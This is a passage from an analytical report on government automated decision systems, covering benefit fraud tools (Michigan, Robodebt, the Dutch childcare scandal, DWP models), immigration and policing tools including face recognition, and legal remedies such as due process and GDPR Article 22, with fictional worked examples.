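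The averaging error in Dana's case was hard to see from her file, which held a quarterly total and no weekly figures. Those were in her employer's payroll. The agency admitted in 2017 that it was often difficult to get employers to supply a weekly breakdown, and it reversed the finding when none arrived. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have earned money while claiming. An investigator who knew that the wages were a quarterly total divided by 13 could still tell that they proved nothing about any particular week, but agency practice was to accept them anyway.

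Only about 7 per cent of people accused of fraud reached an appeal judge. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which nobody appealed. The backlog of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In that local television report, somebody who attended the hearings complains that claimants took time off work and brought their documents, then arrived to find the case dismissed. A dismissal cleared the claimant but produced no decision on the rule used to accuse her.

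Pressure came from people who could see many cases at once. Advocates and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fraud findings made by computer alone that August. The state auditor reported in 2016, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review of every case. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement of the federal suit as putting changes the state had already made into a binding agreement. The state also began refunding more than $20.8 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle that case.

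### Robodebt: a fault that one payslip reveals

From 2015, the Australian government used tax data to look for past benefit overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Recipients had reported their earnings to the welfare agency, Centrelink, every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals from their employers. If the two sources differed and the recipient did not explain why, Centrelink mistakenly spread the annual total evenly across the fortnights and charged the recipient for the apparent overpayment.

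Mia, a fictional casual worker, earns A$2,000 in each of the 13 fortnights from July to December, then loses her shifts and claims benefits for the 13 fortnights to the end of June. She correctly reports no earnings while claiming. Under simplified rules, the benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

Her income for the tax year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, it is $1,000. At that income her benefit should have been lower by

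0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight,

so the system calculates a debt of 13 × $450 = $5,850. Her true debt is zero.

Mia's last payslip, from December, shows $2,000 for the fortnight and $26,000 for the year to date. The fortnightly figure proves that her earnings were uneven, and the year-to-date figure proves that she had earned everything before she claimed. Because averaging is a fixed rule, a reviewer who knows that a program did it can infer that the program will misjudge anyone else whose work stopped and started.

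The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the scheme had removed the checks most likely to uncover such a payslip. Officers had previously investigated discrepancies themselves and could require employers to produce records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the records, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they could not, the scheme used averaging to estimate their earnings. It issued many debts without an official having examined the evidence.

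Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way was inconsistent with the law. In 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on these cases, warned senior management that the scheme was raising false debts. She was the kind of experienced reviewer imagined earlier, but her warning did not stop the scheme.

Tribunal rulings did not stop Centrelink from using averaged income to calculate debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that an average could not prove a debt and that Centrelink had to find evidence of what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. He and other members ruled the same way in other cases that year. Centrelink complied in each of these cases but kept averaging in the rest. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where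 the decision would have been public. The first-level decisions were private, so other recipients and their lawyers could not cite them. The Royal Commission criticised the departments for failing to act on these rulings and recommended that the tribunal publish first-level decisions of legal significance.

Robodebt is poor evidence that individual reviewers cannot see design errors. Carney found the fault by reviewing individual files and asking what the law required the government to prove. The scheme continued because nobody with the power to stop it had to respond to his findings.

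A Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, which the government could not keep private, ended the income averaging. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish her debt. It announced refunds in 2020. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The settlement provided A$112 million on top of the refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

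### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who pay for childcare can claim an allowance from the tax authority. From 2013 the authority used a model, trained on past applications, to score each new one by how likely it was to contain mistakes. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. The model took account of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Citizenship had some relevance, because foreign parents qualified only if they lived in the country lawfully, but a lawful resident's score could rise simply because she was foreign. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

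The officials who examined the applications could not have spotted this from their screens. Unlike DWP's caseworkers, they knew that the applications they were reviewing were considered risky, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

A separate fraud team investigated whole groups of parents, often because they used the same childminding agency. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, described the team's working assumption, called "80/20", that four in five of the parents under investigation were fraudsters. An official who starts with that assumption will find a missing signature more suspicious than an official with an open mind would. The team stopped many parents' allowances before establishing that they had done anything wrong.

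A legal rule about repayment ruined many families. If a parent received €10,000 for the year and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share of the childcare bill, the tax authority read the law as requiring it to take back the entire €10,000. This design error was visible in any single file, and the courts saw it repeatedly. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the authority's reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Its judges could see how harsh the result was but believed the statute left them no choice. The parliamentary inquiry criticised the administrative courts along with the government, parliament and the tax authority.

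The risk model explains only part of the affair, which is often described as entirely the work of an algorithm. The model unfairly selected some families for scrutiny, but many of the worst known cases came from the group investigations. The repayment rule would have harmed anyone it was applied to, however the authority had selected them.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, helped expose the scandal. She represented many parents who had used the same childminding agency, and by comparing their files she could see that the tax authority had treated them as a group. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Journalists and two members of parliament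 continued to pursue the case, and the government resigned in January 2021. Compensation has come mainly through a government scheme that pays each affected parent at least €30,000, rather than through a single lawsuit.

### DWP's fairness figures

DWP analysed the fairness of its Universal Credit advances model in early 2024 but did not publish the results, saying they might help fraudsters. It told the public only that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, asked DWP for the results in January 2025, and that DWP briefed them privately in June and published an analysis of the following year's data in July.

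For each group, DWP calculated how often the model flagged the group's requests compared with those of a reference group, and how often officials then refused the flagged requests. A figure of 2 means twice as often.

| Group | Reference group | Flagged by the model | Refused once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
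| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model flagged claimants aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and officials then refused them little more than half as often. The extra flags were mostly a waste of everybody's time. The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many more people were flagged and then paid. If r is the first figure in a row, d is the second, and q is the share of flagged requests that officials refuse in the reference group, a group's relative chance of being flagged and then cleared is

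r(1 − dq) / (1 − q).

DWP does not give q in the assessment. If q were 30 per cent, the figure for claimants aged 55 to 65 would be 3.3. For any q above zero, it would be more than 2.8.

The evidence about nationality is harder to interpret, because the nearly equal refusal rates for UK and non-UK nationals could mean that the model was equally accurate about both. But DWP and the National Audit Office treat the result as a sign that the model flagged too many non-UK nationals, because it flagged them 2.27 times as often and a refusal rate no higher than average does not explain why. Either way, if the officials' refusals were right, an honest non-UK national was at least 2.27 times as likely to have her payment delayed.

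*DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, says that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The 2025 figures support the claim about age and partly support the one about nationality. The figures for illness point the other way, since the model flagged people who had reported an illness about a third as often as others. But illness is not the same as disability in law, and DWP could not test disability directly because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP could analyse.

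The caseworkers who handled these requests could not have found the age pattern, because they did not know which requests the model had chosen. DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million in three years, a modest sum compared with the £0.8 billion the department paid out in advances in 2024–25 alone.

### Choosing which Universal Credit claims to review

A much larger programme checks people already receiving Universal Credit. In a Targeted Case Review, an agent asks the claimant for evidence, such as bank statements, and interviews her by telephone. She has two weeks to send the evidence, and DWP may suspend her payments if she misses the deadline. The programme grew from seven agents in February 2022 to about 6,000 three years later, many of them employed by a contractor. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson studied the programme by interviewing 22 claimants. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits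 Administration* (2026), they question whether DWP can keep the process fair at this scale, given what similar programmes have done abroad.

DWP has so far used simple rules to choose which claims to review, and has picked some at random. In 2026 it confirmed that it was testing a machine learning model to help choose them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. DWP says that its staff will make every decision and that it must keep some of the model's criteria secret. Sarah Healey, its most senior official, said that DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

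The same article cites a claim by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at the University of York, that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. The claim is accurate for the period to March 2025. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) records 1,149,940 reviews, of which 243,600 (21.2 per cent) found an error and about 906,000 found none. The errors include underpayments, so the share of reviews that found an overpayment was lower. The share that found any error fell from 32 per cent in the first year to 24 and then 20.

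The reviews found errors in 21 per cent of claims, whereas DWP had expected 24 per cent in 2024–25. Its annual fraud statistics, which come from a random sample of claims, also found errors in 24 per cent. On those numbers, choosing claims at random would have worked better than targeting. DWP reasonably objects that the comparison is unfair, because the annual sample counts any error above 10p while the reviews look for larger ones. It also says that targeting increases the share of claims in which reviews find errors by about 12 percentage points. If that is true, untargeted reviews would find errors in perhaps one claim in ten. DWP could easily settle the matter by publishing separate results for the claims that the programme chose at random.

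A model could raise the success rate, but its precision would fall as errors became rarer. Overpayments fell from 9.7 to 8.5 per cent of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

The results of past reviews would be better training data than the refusals behind the advances model, because agents see more evidence and some of the claims were chosen at random. However, the National Audit Office has complained since 2018–19 that DWP blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits when its own records show that income. A model trained on such labels could treat people as risky because DWP had not checked its own files. DWP also does not explain in its published review figures how it counts claimants who never reply. Michigan's experience shows who might struggle to respond to official messages, and the model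 would learn to pick those people if DWP counted non-replies as errors.

### The reviews that nobody investigates

The review programme has also led to a design change, a kind of success that seldom prompts an inquiry. Agents kept finding people who had not reported changes in their lives, such as a new job or partner. From these cases together, DWP concluded that the fault lay partly in how it asked for this information, and decided to make claimants confirm their details periodically. It expects this to save about £1 billion over five years.

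Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the reports describe cases in which review failed. They can explain why Carney's rulings and Palmen's memo changed nothing, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the next such warning is to be ignored, because they don't count the faulty systems that reviewers stopped in time. Ten inquiries into faulty benefit systems could produce the same reports whether reviewers had stopped two other faulty systems or 90.

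An agency could collect the missing numbers fairly cheaply by recording every flag that staff dismissed, every fault they reported, and what managers did in response. Michigan's review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so it left out those whom staff had cleared.

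## Case reports from immigration and policing

Ruth at least received a letter explaining how to challenge the refusal. Many immigration and police tools affect people earlier, when officials choose whose application to examine closely or whom to investigate, and nobody has to tell the people chosen. A traveller stopped at a border for extra questions may never learn that a database entry was the reason.

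Extra scrutiny can also produce the evidence against a person. If officers spend ten minutes on one application and an hour on another, they will probably find more gaps in the second, and those gaps may be real. If they then refuse the second application, the refusal looks like proof that it deserved the hour. A reviewer would need to know what an hour's work would have found in the first application to tell whether it did.

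Governments often keep these tools secret so that applicants and suspects cannot exploit them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from lawsuits, leaks and campaign groups. These sources tend to mix what a document records with inferences about how it affects what officials do.

### The UK visa streaming tool

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used software called the streaming tool to sort visa applications by how much scrutiny they needed. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) describes a loop:

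1. The ministry kept a list of "suspect" nationalities. A nationality could join the list if it had a high number of "adverse events", such as people overstaying or working without permission. A refused visa application also counted as an adverse event.
2. The tool rated each application red, amber or green. Applicants with a listed nationality automatically got red. Other nationalities could contribute to a red or amber rating in combination with other factors.
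3. Caseworkers spent more time on red applications and had to justify approving one to a more senior officer.
4. About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, against 48.59 per cent of red ones.
5. Each refusal became a new adverse event for the applicant's nationality and helped to keep it on the list.

A simple example shows how the loop could keep a nationality on the list. Suppose applicants from countries A and B are equally good. Caseworkers refuse 6 in 100 after ordinary scrutiny and 10 in 100 after close scrutiny, and the ministry lists any country with more than 8 refusals per 100. One year, by chance, A has 9 refusals per 100 and B has 6. A joins the list, gets close scrutiny and has 10 refusals per 100 the next year, so it stays on the list while B stays off. This difference can last indefinitely even though the applicants are alike. The real list also counted other adverse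 events, so the effect may have been weaker.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court with Foxglove, a legal non-profit. Foxglove argued that a red rating made caseworkers give more weight to evidence against the applicant, and cited the gap in success rates. That gap is weak evidence on its own, because any sensible tool would rate weaker applications red. The ministry could have measured the effect of the ratings by hiding or changing them for a random sample of applications. The Department for Work and Pensions avoids influencing caseworkers in this way by not showing them the score from its advances model.

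British equality law protects people from discrimination by nationality, but ministers can authorise a "more rigorous examination" of some nationalities' applications, so using nationality was not automatically unlawful. Foxglove argued that the tool went further and influenced the decisions themselves. It said a 2017 report by the independent borders inspector had described the tool as a "de facto decision-making tool". Foxglove also argued that the feedback loop was irrational, since the tool classed applications as risky merely because it had done so in the past.

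No judge ruled on these arguments. Trendall (2020), in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, reports that the groups filed the claim in June 2020. On 3 August government lawyers wrote that the ministry would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. According to Statewatch, a civil liberties group, the ministry promised in the letter to assess the effects on equality and data protection and to complete the redesign by 30 October. The ministry said it would ignore nationality in the meantime but denied that the tool discriminated. The BBC reported that the ministry also rejected Foxglove's description of the tool as "speedy boarding for white people".

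Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an announcement by the claimants' barristers, presents the withdrawal as the end of a racially discriminatory algorithm. The ministry never conceded that the algorithm was racially discriminatory, but it confirmed in a letter that the tool used nationality, and the ministerial authorisation counted refusals as adverse events. The loop was therefore a documented part of the design, but the size of its effect remains unknown.

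A caseworker could have worked out the feedback loop by reading the authorisation, without any statistics, but she could not have found it by reviewing an individual application. If a red-rated file lacked a bank statement, she had good grounds to refuse it, but she could not tell from that file how often caseworkers overlooked the same omission in green-rated ones.

A different label might reduce the problem. Daly, in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, compares the streaming tool with Canadian software that sorted some temporary visa applications by complexity. The software automatically approved eligibility for the simplest applications, and officers decided the others. Daly sees no obvious trigger for confirmation bias, because "complex" does not mean "likely to fail". Officers could still learn to equate the two, and Daly accepts that the label would be a problem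 if it changed how strictly they examined an application.

### Recommendations that officials must explain rejecting

The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. The training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for European residents.

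According to Privacy International, officials must explain why if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group infers that officials with targets and a backlog will approve recommendations without much thought. This is plausible, because Polish job centre clerks had to justify only their changes and rarely made any. But the group gives no figures for how often officials accept recommendations or how often they are right to. Asking officials to explain a random sample of their acceptances would remove part of the incentive to accept and create a record of how carefully they had checked.

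The Home Office has described IPIC as a system of rules that does not learn from data. If so, an official who knew a rule and saw it produce a wrong result in one case could infer that it would do so in others. Migrants and their lawyers cannot do this because they do not know the rules. The ICO, Britain's information and data protection regulator, decided in 2024 that the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents to protect the operation of immigration controls.

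The ministry is similarly secretive about a model that selects possible sham marriages for investigation. Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to combat the code*, reports that the Public Law Project asked for the model's criteria and lost before two tribunals. A couple under investigation therefore can't tell whether the model chose them for a good reason. Sinclair adds that a claimant can hardly disprove a department's claim of meaningful human oversight, because the department holds nearly all the information.

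In August 2025 Privacy International (2025) complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used to review the electronic tagging of migrants. It argued that people appeared to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. The 94-page complaint could lead the regulator to ban unlawful uses of the tools, according to Computer Weekly. Open Rights Group, another campaign group, also lists IPIC among the Home Office's tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI*, which relays a Guardian story about the group's report. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions.

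### Border records that officers could not correct

In October 2024 the Home Office replaced the system that border officers use to check travellers against government records. A dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system in real time. Under the new one, called Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct a record, and officers had no dedicated way to report a mistake.

ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that in the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer make the corrections. Managers had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents,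 and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records.

These were mostly case errors, and officers noticed thousands of them once they had somewhere to report them. Before that, an officer could let a wrongly stopped traveller through without correcting the record, so she could be stopped again on her next trip. Infosecurity Magazine's *Home Office Reprimanded After GDPR Failure at the Border* reports that none of the affected travellers had complained, perhaps because the ministry never told them the real reason for the stop.

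### Checking an estimated age or a summary

Other Home Office tools give officials information that is hard to check. From 2027 the ministry plans to use facial age estimation on young asylum seekers, whose legal protections depend on whether they are under 18. According to The Week's *The UK’s AI experiment on children seeking asylum*, a leaked official report found that the software was least accurate for migrants from countries such as Eritrea and Sudan. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, estimates were wrong by 4.6 years on average. An audit by Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that the technology classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults.

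The ministry says the estimate is an additional source of information that does not overrule an officer's judgment. But an officer who sees a girl without papers and an estimate of 19 may have no reliable way to tell that the software overestimates the ages of girls like her. Officers may never learn the girl's true age, so experience may not improve their judgment. Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) says the software performed worse for Africans in the ministry's own tests, and predicts that officers will come to treat its advice as authoritative. Those tests are evidence about the software, not about how officers will respond to it, so the prediction remains untested until they use it.

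An asylum caseworker can, in principle, check an AI summary of an interview against the transcript. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reports that about 9 per cent of the summaries in a government pilot were inaccurate, and that some caseworkers said the summaries lacked references to the transcript. A caseworker can catch omissions by reading the whole interview, but she then loses most of the time the tool is supposed to save.

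### The US immigration detention score

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013. After arresting someone for deportation, officers used it to help decide whether to detain or release the person until the hearing. The software rated the person's risk of absconding and danger to the public, then recommended detention or release, or left the choice to a supervisor.

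In 2017 ICE changed its software so that it no longer recommended releasing anyone, even people it still rated as low-risk. Reuters, which revealed the change in 2018, reported that officers could still override the software and release someone.

The New York Civil Liberties Union obtained figures for ICE's New York office through a freedom of information request. From 2013 to June 2017 the office released about 47 per cent of the people whom the software rated low-risk, but from June 2017 to September 2019 it released about 3 per cent.

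The software change may not have caused the fall. The Trump administration had ordered more detention in January 2017, and officers might have detained these people whatever the software recommended. Albright's study of Kentucky gives some reason to think the recommendation mattered too, because a lenient recommendation alone made judges there more lenient. An ICE officer who released someone after 2017 could no longer point to an official recommendation if that person disappeared.

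Officers could have discovered this design error without statistics, because anyone who had used the software before 2017 would soon have noticed that it had stopped recommending release. They had no reason to act on it, since their agency had made the change on purpose. The organisation filed a class action, *Velesaca v. Wolf*, in 2020. A federal judge found that the office had probably adopted an unlawful policy of refusing release to nearly everyone, and ordered it to make individual decisions.

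### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police often have a picture of a suspect but no name. Face-recognition software can compare the picture with millions of stored photographs and return the most similar faces. Even software that wrongly matches only one pair of strangers in a million will produce about ten false matches when it searches ten million photographs of other people. Edakoth and colleagues point out that a search therefore needs a stricter threshold than a comparison with one photograph to give the same protection against a false match.

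In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. In March 2019 the Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's security video with stored photographs and picked out an old driving licence picture of Robert Williams. They warned in their report that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. A Detroit detective then put the licence picture in a set of six and showed the set to a security contractor who had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. She chose Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still beside his face, and the detectives could see that it showed someone else.

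The contractor had only repeated the software's comparison, so what seemed to be a second piece of evidence was not independent of the first. Witnesses who saw the crime themselves can also identify the wrong person, because the software finds the person who looks most like the culprit.

Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect from six photographs 70 per cent of the time. If police found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent suspect should look no more like the culprit than the other five people do, so the witness would pick him about one time in six. She is then 0.70 / 0.167 = 4.2 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. A detective who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before she chose should now put the probability of guilt at about 81 per cent. But if the software found the suspect, an innocent man may resemble the culprit so closely that the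 witness would pick him 60 per cent of the time. She is then only 0.70 / 0.60 = 1.17 times as likely to pick him if he is guilty, and her choice raises the probability of guilt from 50 to about 54 per cent, though she may be just as confident as in the fingerprint case.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023 after face-recognition software matched her to a woman in a video and the victim picked her from a set of photographs. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a similar match and photo identification, though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In both cases, police had information that should have made them doubt the match.

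Officers' own comparisons have also failed. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link Angela Lipps to a bank fraud, and a detective who looked at her driving licence and social media pictures agreed that she resembled the suspect. She spent more than five months in jail in 2025 before bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. In January 2026 Thames Valley Police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary about 100 miles from his home. The force defended the arrest by saying that officers had made their own visual assessment after the software's match. As in the Detroit case, the officers' comparison used the same kind of evidence as the software's. The volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues wrongly accepted about a fifth of the hardest false matches, even without knowing what the software had concluded.

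The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. It also found that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it examined had arrested people identified by the software, without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The eight cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests followed a match and police often don't tell defendants that they used the software. Some innocent people may have pleaded guilty without learning how police found them.

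Williams settled his lawsuit against Detroit in 2024 for $300,000 and new rules on face recognition. Police there may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence that connects the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

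These rules are more useful than the warning on the 2019 report because they require officers to look beyond the photographs. A phone's location, a bank record or a person's height can show that a match is wrong even when the two faces look alike. Individual review can work well for this kind of case error if the reviewer has to seek new evidence.

### Error rates in British police searches

A wrong match is a case error, but facial recognition software has a design error if it tends to produce more wrong matches for one group. British police use such software to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a match. At one setting, this happened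 in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9 per cent.

At those rates, 10,000 searches for each group would produce false matches in 4 searches for white people and 550 for Black people. An officer who rejected one of the 550 would correct that mistake but learn nothing about searches for white people. The laboratory could measure the difference because it knew the right answer in every search. The Court of Appeal had found this kind of test missing in *Bridges*.

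Police leaders responded to the findings by raising the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained, according to documents reported by the Guardian. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Some of the lost matches would have been correct, so the forces had a reason to object. But restoring the lower threshold meant accepting many more false matches for Black and Asian people, and an officer checking one match would have had no part in that decision. The Home Office said it had bought new software with no statistically significant bias and would test it in 2026.

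### Chicago's list of people at risk of shootings

Chicago police began using the Strategic Subject List in 2013 to predict who would be involved in a shooting. Later versions gave people a score from 0 to 500 based on facts such as age, past arrests and whether they had been shot or assaulted. The score combined the risk of being the shooter with the risk of being the victim, so an officer could not tell from a high score whether the person needed protection or investigation.

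*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated an early version that listed 426 people. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims over the following year were on the list. In a city of about 2.7 million, people on the list were still roughly 47 times as likely to be killed as the average resident (3 / 426 against 405 / 2,700,000). The model had found people at unusual risk, but it missed over 99 per cent of the victims, and over 99 per cent of the people it listed were not killed.

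Being on the list did not make people less likely to become victims of a shooting, but it did make them more likely to be arrested for one than similar people who were not listed. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects after shootings. If so, it could have helped police solve crimes, or led them to focus on listed people and overlook other suspects. Arrest figures alone can't show which happened. The police department objected that it had since improved the model.

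In a 2020 advisory, the city's inspector general found that the scores from later versions of the model were unreliable, that the department had not properly trained officers to use them, and that it had poor control over who could see them. The scores also counted arrests that had not led to a conviction, so a person whom a court had cleared could face more police attention because of the arrest. An officer who checked the record could find it correct, because the arrest had taken place.

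Chicago stopped using the model in November 2019, shortly before the inspector published these findings. Predictive tools remain common elsewhere. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 British police forces that had used them, almost three-quarters of the total. It also concluded that the systems "supercharge racism". To test that claim in a particular force, researchers would need to know whom its officers stopped or arrested because of a prediction, and what the officers would have done without it.

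## Procedural remedies: notice, reasons, appeal and human intervention

People cannot contest a decision they do not know about. A couple under investigation for a sham marriage may never learn that a model selected them, and even Ruth's refusal letter did not mention the model. Procedural remedies are meant to make it possible for such people to object, by telling them about the decision, giving them reasons and letting them take their case to someone who can change the result.

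### The case for procedure

The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article about American benefit systems, argues that before a government takes away someone's liberty or property, it owes them a reason, a chance to respond and a human who has to listen. It adds that an appeal can come too late to help. Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana, lost her health cover under an automated system because she missed an appointment while in hospital, and her appeal succeeded the day after she died.

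In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that software blurs the line between making rules and applying them. American agencies traditionally make rules in public, after inviting comments, and then give individuals a hearing when they apply those rules. A programmer who translates a policy into code may change it by mistake, and the program then applies the changed rule to thousands of people who have had neither a chance to comment nor a useful hearing. Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted hearing officers to learn about automation bias and to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's result.

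An audit trail would have helped the Colorado patients who lost Medicaid because of income limits that no law contained. It would have named the rule, and a lawyer could have looked for that rule in the statute. An audit trail would help Ruth less, because it would show her inputs and her score of 0.34, and her lawyer would have no statute to compare them with.

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost. It ruled that the government could stop the payments before holding a hearing. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before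 the government cut off welfare, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

Suppose software cuts the home care of Ben, a fictional disabled man, by $15,000 a year. His interest is strong, because he may be unable to wash or eat without help. A letter listing the facts the software used would cost almost nothing and would let him correct a wrong entry, so the test supports requiring one. An expert examination of the software might cost $60,000, four times what Ben stands to lose in a year, so the test probably doesn't support requiring one for his case alone. Citron argues that a court should treat the examination as a fixed cost that benefits everyone in the same position. If the same fault has cut the care of 2,000 people by similar amounts, $30 million a year is at stake, and the examination is worth paying for if it has even a 0.2 per cent chance of correcting the fault.

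Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, also law professors, examined what a challenge should involve in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They point out that a law can set out the steps in detail or leave them vague, and can give people a substantive rule to rely on or only a procedure. American credit card law, for example, defines a billing error and sets deadlines for the card issuer to answer a complaint. European data protection law gives people the right to contest certain automated decisions but does not specify how, or what would make a decision wrong. An agency could hear Ruth's complaint about her fraud score and still keep the score, because no rule defines which scores are unacceptable.

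### European limits on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Public bodies usually rely on the third exception. The authorising legislation must then contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them.

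An organisation can avoid a rule that covers only decisions based "solely" on automation by adding an official who signs the result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left with a lender that did not know how the score worked and an agency that said it had not made the decision.

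The ruling could matter to public bodies that rely on scores. Polish job centre clerks, who rarely changed their software's results, seem to have drawn strongly on them. A system like DWP's would be harder to classify, because its officials do not see the score when they decide. But its flag delays the payment, so a court would have to decide whether a delay of a day or so has a "similarly significant" effect on someone with no money.

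A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the personal data to reach the result. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

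Under that ruling, a useful letter would tell Ruth that her hostel address had put her score above the threshold. She could then explain why she has no tenancy agreement before an official refused her for lacking one. The letter would not show whether the model had wrongly flagged other hostel residents.

### When human involvement is meaningful

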